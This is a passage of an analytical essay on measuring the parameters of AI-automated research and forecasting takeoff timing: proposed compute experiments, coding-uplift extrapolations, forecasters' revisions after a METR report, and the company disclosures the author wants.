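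The timing of changes in progress can also distinguish the two pairs of values that fit the same steady history. If research input suddenly quadruples and then stays constant, progress immediately becomes 1.7 times as fast when p is 0.4, and 3 times as fast when p is 0.8. Afterwards, each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by 19 percent when β is 0.3, and by 34 percent when β is 0.6. Researchers can therefore infer p from the initial response and β from the later slowdown.

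However, OpenAI presumably gave its coding agents more compute because they had become more useful. The surge in AI labor therefore coincided with an improvement in AI, and an analyst who ignored this would credit the extra compute with some of the gains from better models. The Stockfish tests have the same problem. It would help if a company increased its AI labor for an unrelated reason, such as an early delivery of chips.

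Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort also gives the wrong return during a surge in research effort. Suppose the true return to research is 1, and research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. If research effort then grows tenfold in one year, software efficiency improves about 5.3-fold, and dividing the growth rates gives a return of 0.72. Someone who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that ideas had become much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as a task for future work.

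### Changing one input at a time

Companies can also run experiments that vary labor and compute in ways the historical data do not. If a company doubles both, the CES function gives twice the combined input at every ρ, so the company can estimate p from the change in the pace of progress. It can estimate labor's weight from the effect of a small change in labor alone, and ρ from the effect of a large one.

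A company could make the large change without hiring anyone, by giving some of its teams much less compute, because the severity of a bottleneck in the CES function depends on the ratio of labor to compute. With equal weights and no duplicated work, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would work at 32, 28 or 24 percent of its old speed for ρ = 0, −0.2 or −0.4. With a hundredth of its compute, it would work at 10, 6 or 4 percent. A company can therefore already create the ratios of an early takeoff, and at those ratios a standard error of 20 percent is good enough.

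This is a strong argument for the experiments that Ho and Whitfill called for. But a team with a hundredth of its usual compute can't run near-frontier experiments, and good progress on small models wouldn't show that it could make good progress on large ones. The team would also need time to adapt, so a short experiment might make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it would be after a few months. And an experiment with a few teams may not reveal duplication across a whole company.

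Experiments with today's AI avoid some of the uncertainty about human labor, because researchers can separately vary the number of AI copies, their speed and the model's quality. But these experiments can't show what an AI much better than any existing researcher would do with the same chips.

### Knowing the combination may be enough

Some questions don't require separate values for every parameter. In the epidemic example, the early growth rate is enough to forecast next week's cases, though not how many people will eventually catch the disease. Similarly, the two pairs of values for p and β give the same forecast of software progress as long as research input keeps growing steadily.

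Whether AI can sustain an acceleration depends on the product of the three terms that Cunningham and colleagues use. They point out that this product doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capabilities. If Epoch AI redefined the ECI so that every model scored twice as many points, each point would raise research effort by half as much, but each gain in software efficiency would add twice as many points, so the product would stay the same. To estimate it, researchers only need to measure how much total research effort increases when AI gets slightly better, without a complete theory of how people, AI and compute work together.

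That makes the product a much better quantity to measure than ρ or β alone. But it describes the feedback at one moment and leaves out the size of the jump at full automation. In the earlier example, the product is the same for the four-month takeoff and the six-day one.

The table lists the main parameters by when data could pin them down.

| Parameter | When it is identifiable | What would identify it |
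|---|---|---|
| Return to research when labor and compute grow together | Now, roughly | Growth of software efficiency divided by growth of research effort, while both are steady |
| Labor's current weight in research | Now, if companies publish their spending | Labor's share of research spending, if companies divide their budgets well |
| Duplication of work (p) | With experiments | Changing labor and compute by the same factor |
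| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | With experiments | Dividing p by the return to research |
| Substitution between today's researchers and compute (ρ) | With experiments | Giving some teams a tenth or a hundredth of their usual compute |
| Gain in research effort from slightly better AI | With experiments | Giving similar researchers older and newer models |
| Substitution when AI is far better than any human researcher | Only during takeoff | Progress on a nearly fixed stock of chips |
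| Difficulty of the last research tasks | Only during takeoff or just before it | The improvement in AI needed to automate them |
| Whether β stays the same as software improves | Only during takeoff | The pace of progress over many doublings |
| Distance to the limits of software | Only late in a takeoff, except where engineering sets a known limit | A slowdown that additional research effort doesn't reverse |

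## How soon could data settle the disagreement, and which data are missing?

Some of the missing measurements would take a few weeks and others about a year, so their usefulness depends on how soon AI companies automate their own research. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simple extrapolation of coding uplift that estimates the time until the automated coder, which is the first part of the wait for automated research.

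### The time left

If u is today's coding uplift, d the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, and A the uplift that an automated coder would provide, then

time left = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians of 2-fold, five months and 20-fold give 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
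|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 14 months | 59 | July 2031 |
| Coding uplift is now 1.2-fold | 33 | May 2029 |
| Coding uplift is now 1.04-fold | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| An automated coder provides 32-fold uplift | 25 | September 2028 |

The 3.6-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The 14-month figure is the slow end of Kwa's range, which covers all research labor. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04-fold figure from METR's follow-up trial as something like a lower bound. The 32-fold threshold is the median in the full AI Futures Model.

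An error in today's uplift moves the date less than an error in the doubling time. If the true excess is half of what Kokotajlo thinks, the date slips by five months, but if the doubling time is twice as long as he thinks, it slips by 21 months.

But measuring the doubling time is slow. Suppose the excess can be measured with a standard error of about 30 percent, and the true doubling time is five months. Two measurements six months apart would typically give a doubling time between 3.5 and 9 months and a remaining wait between 11 and 27 months. Two measurements a year apart would narrow these ranges to between 4 and 6.5 months and between 8 and 12 months, but more than half of the 21 months would have passed by then.

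Others expected a longer wait. In August, Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He thought the model's estimates of 70 and nearly 90 percent were too confident, partly because companies may find it harder to make AI reason soundly and behave as intended than to make it technically skilled, which would slow growth in uplift. Kwa's median for 99 percent automation is 2032. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning research.

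### How the forecasters changed their minds

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved by years in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back from 2027 to about the end of 2029, partly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that large gaps separate doing well on benchmarks from doing the real work. In December 2025, the new AI Futures Model forecast the automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki).

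Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December and April, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August revision hardly changed the dates, but Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue nearly agreed. He also noted that if progress continued at 75 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028.

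That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

The biggest change in forecasts came in November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher, and therefore full automation, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

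Lifland and colleagues cite METR's report as their biggest reason. They take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. With a labor share of 0.4, that speed-up would require a 3.8-fold uplift in research labor. They then estimated the date of full automation in several ways.

| Method | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
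| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement adds little. The earliest date is the least convincing, because it comes from keeping only the simulations that match the reported 1.7-fold speed-up. That treats the speed-up as certain, although METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3-fold. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4 percent of the simulations had a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold by November. If METR would be ten times as likely to report such a speed-up when it is real as when it isn't, its report raises the chance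 that it is real only to about 29 percent.

The model may be wrong, in which case its 4 percent shouldn't count for much. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusions. For takeoff, the explanation matters more than the date. If AI's research taste has improved faster than they assumed, the later stages should also be faster. If AI coders only became useful sooner, automation comes earlier, but the takeoff that follows need not be shorter.

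When Lifland and colleagues required their simulations to match one more data point, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. This is because most simulations that reach 1.7-fold by November accelerate faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Monthly speed-up figures from Anthropic going back to 2025 would narrow the possibilities much further.

According to thezvi, the METR report surprised both METR's own team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. Thezvi thinks full automation in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

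Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using OpenAI's and Google's records of AI doing real work. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released records as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right, either because the companies differ or because research can speed up a lot while AI still fails at long tasks. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing similar task records, and OpenAI could help by letting METR assess it as it assessed Anthropic.

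### What companies keep private

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. The published report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it couldn't.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defends the redactions for commercial reasons and because the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

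A company that wants the industry to slow down has good reason to worry about helping other developers, but publishing a summary statistic would help them much less than publishing the details of an algorithm. If Anthropic published how much one ECI point raises its research effort, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build AI systems that do research. It would learn that they are worth paying for, which every leading company already believes.

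The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on takeoff speed. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't see the reasons for those changes or judge whether they would find them convincing.

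Anthropic has committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company as part of its plan for slowing the frontier. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from that plan, and he has promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. The embedded evaluators could repeat METR's estimate every few months, which would be far more useful than a single report. But if the company can redact most of their evidence too, the public will still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

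Anthropic is also preparing to go public. Epoch AI used filings by MiniMax and Z.ai to work out how those companies divided their research compute. Anthropic's filing could reveal something similar, though it wouldn't have to separate compute used for AI labor from compute used for experiments.

*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed using these figures to pace the industry. To estimate algorithmic progress from them, researchers would also need to know how much compute was used for each data point. The figures also leave out gains from post-training.

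### Numbers that companies already have

Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to disclose the training compute of new models, the breakdown of their research spending, and the share of their advances that AI made. Companies could disclose the first two without running new experiments.

Companies wouldn't have to publish exact figures for training compute. If a model's score rises by 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then misstating compute by a factor of 1.5 changes the expected score by less than 3 points. The frontier gains 14 or 15 points a year. A company could therefore round the number, or publish only the ratio of one model's compute to the next's, and outsiders could still estimate how much of a gain came from software.

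In the second calculation of feedback strength, the loop can sustain itself only if running AI takes up at least half of research spending. The actual share is the weakest guess in that calculation, and spending figures from companies would replace it. Companies could publish figures for several past years at once, which would show whether money is moving towards AI labor or towards experiments.

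In November 2026, AI Futures Project called for verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, describing them as a first step towards pacing frontier AI development. Verification matters because a company might want to look slower to regulators or faster to investors. Companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials.

When companies measure the share of advances made by AI, they should weight each advance by how much it improved training. If AI finds ten improvements that each cut the compute needed for training by 2 percent, and people find two that each cut it in half, AI has made 83 percent of the advances but only about 13 percent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Companies would also need a rule for advances that people and AI made together, which are probably the majority at present. Keeping a consistent record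 for three months would be better than assigning credit for past work from memory.

### Asking managers about twice the staff

A survey could ask research managers how much faster their algorithms would have improved last year with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If the survey counts AI labor as staff, the answers would give rough values for two parameters.

Suppose the typical answers are that progress would be 1.25, 1.4 and 1.75 times as fast. Doubling everything then makes progress only 1.75 times as fast, so the exponent for duplicated work, p, is log₂(1.75), or about 0.81. Labor's weight is log(1.25)/log(1.75), or about 0.4.

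The survey could also detect very strong complementarity. If a manager thinks that more staff alone or more compute alone would achieve nothing, but that both together would nearly double the pace, then in that manager's view neither input can replace the other at all. To distinguish between the milder values of ρ used in most takeoff models, the survey would need questions about working with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, which managers have less experience with.

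These answers would be guesses, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be. But managers decide every quarter whether to ask for more people or more chips, so they have already thought about this question. Companies could also check the answers later, since their compute tends to double within a year.

### Experiments that take months

A company could run the kind of experiment Ho and Whitfill called for by giving some teams a hundredth of their usual compute and measuring their speed with a standard error of about 20 percent. If the output of similar teams typically varies by about 60 percent, that precision would require about 18 teams with normal compute budgets and 18 with reduced ones.

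Other projects could use the compute taken from the second group, so the experiment would mainly take staff time. With five people per team and three months of work, the company would give up most of the output of about 22 researcher-years. Leading companies could spare that much work, but one that thinks it is in a race may not want to. A company could halve the number of teams by having each one work under both budgets in a random order, although what a team learned in the first period would affect its work in the second.

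Scaling studies test whether an algorithm that helps a small model helps a large one as much. They would show how much of past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, and whether AI researchers could learn from small experiments during a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips. Comparing an old algorithm with a new one at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of a frontier training run would use about 22 percent of that run's compute. That is too much compute to repeat the comparison for dozens of algorithms, but companies probably already have results from many such comparisons, which they ran to decide what to include in their large models.

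Trials of successive AI models on real research would directly measure how better AI affects algorithmic progress. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using an older or a newer model, give every team the same amount of compute, and score how much each team improved the algorithms. Scoring the improvement rather than the hours saved would avoid having to guess how much labor contributes to that progress.

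With two models 8 ECI points apart, the newer one should raise research effort about 3-fold if the loop is at the threshold, 2-fold on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent per point, and 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold on Naam's estimate. These predictions differ enough that even a fairly small trial could separate the highest from the lowest. Recruitment should be easier than in METR's trials because nobody would have to work without AI, though some researchers would still resent getting the older model.

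### When each answer could arrive

The dates in the table are rough estimates that assume work starts in December 2026 and companies cooperate.

| Measurement | Parameter | Result that favors a faster takeoff | Result that favors a slower takeoff | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models | Growth of software efficiency | Compute grew steadily while capabilities sped up | A few unusually large runs explain the gains | January 2027 |
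| Division of research spending | Labor's weight, value of extra AI copies | AI labor takes a large and growing share | Money moves to experiments as AI labor gets cheaper | February 2027 |
| Survey of managers | Labor's weight, duplication | Twice the staff helps nearly as much as twice everything | Twice the staff adds little | February 2027 |
| Weighted log of advances | AI's contribution to research effort | AI finds some of the largest advances | AI finds many small ones | April 2027 |
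| METR-style assessment of a second company | AI's effect on overall progress | A similar speed-up | Little or none | April 2027 |
| Trial of successive models | Gain in research effort per ECI point | 15 percent or more | 3 percent or less | Summer 2027 |
| Randomized compute budgets | Substitution between labor and compute | Teams keep 10 percent of their speed with a hundredth of the compute | They keep 4 percent or less | Autumn 2027 |
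| New scaling studies | Return to research on fixed chips | Algorithms help as much at small scale | Most gains appear only at large scale | Late 2027 |

METR's work inside Anthropic shows how quickly good access can produce findings. METR spent eleven weeks there and published a week later, although Anthropic had begun arranging the assessment earlier in the year.

If full automation arrives in February 2027, only a few disclosures and surveys could come before it, and governments would have no time to act on them. If it arrives in late 2027, as most of the November methods predict, results from the trial of successive models might be available a few months before. If an automated coder arrives in May 2028 and full automation some time later, companies could finish every measurement in the table and repeat the most informative ones with better AI.

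Companies should therefore start the slow experiments without waiting for the answers that are easier to get. A trial that begins in December 2026 would produce results before most of the forecast dates, but delaying it for six months of discussion could easily make the results too late.

A deliberate slowdown would also give researchers more time to measure. If it had lengthened Kokotajlo's doubling time from five months to ten, starting in August, the automated coder would have been 42 months away instead of 21, which would have put its arrival in early 2030.
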